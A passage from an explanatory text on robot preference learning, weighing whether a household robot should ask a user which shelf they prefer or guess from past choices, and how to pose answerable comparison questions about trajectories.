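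Now suppose the robot knows that this user once chose the bottom shelf over the top one, and that such choices match the user's real preference 95% of the time. Then $p$ falls to about 7%, and using the bottom shelf without asking is worth about 9.3 on average, compared with 9 for asking.

Guessing brings back the problem of units, because the robot has to weigh a mistake about one group against a mistake about the other. Asking the user avoids this if the answer is reliable, because the robot then needs only that user's order of preference. The robot still has to judge whether the question is worth the user's time.

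The robot has to ask a question that people can answer. Anyone can name a shelf, but few people could say which of two sets of 13 weights describes them. For harder tasks, the robot could show two trajectories that the modes rank differently and ask which is better. If a person's mode stays the same, the robot can remember the answer instead of asking again for each banana. If the mode changes with mood, as when the timid driver is in a hurry, an earlier answer may no longer be right.
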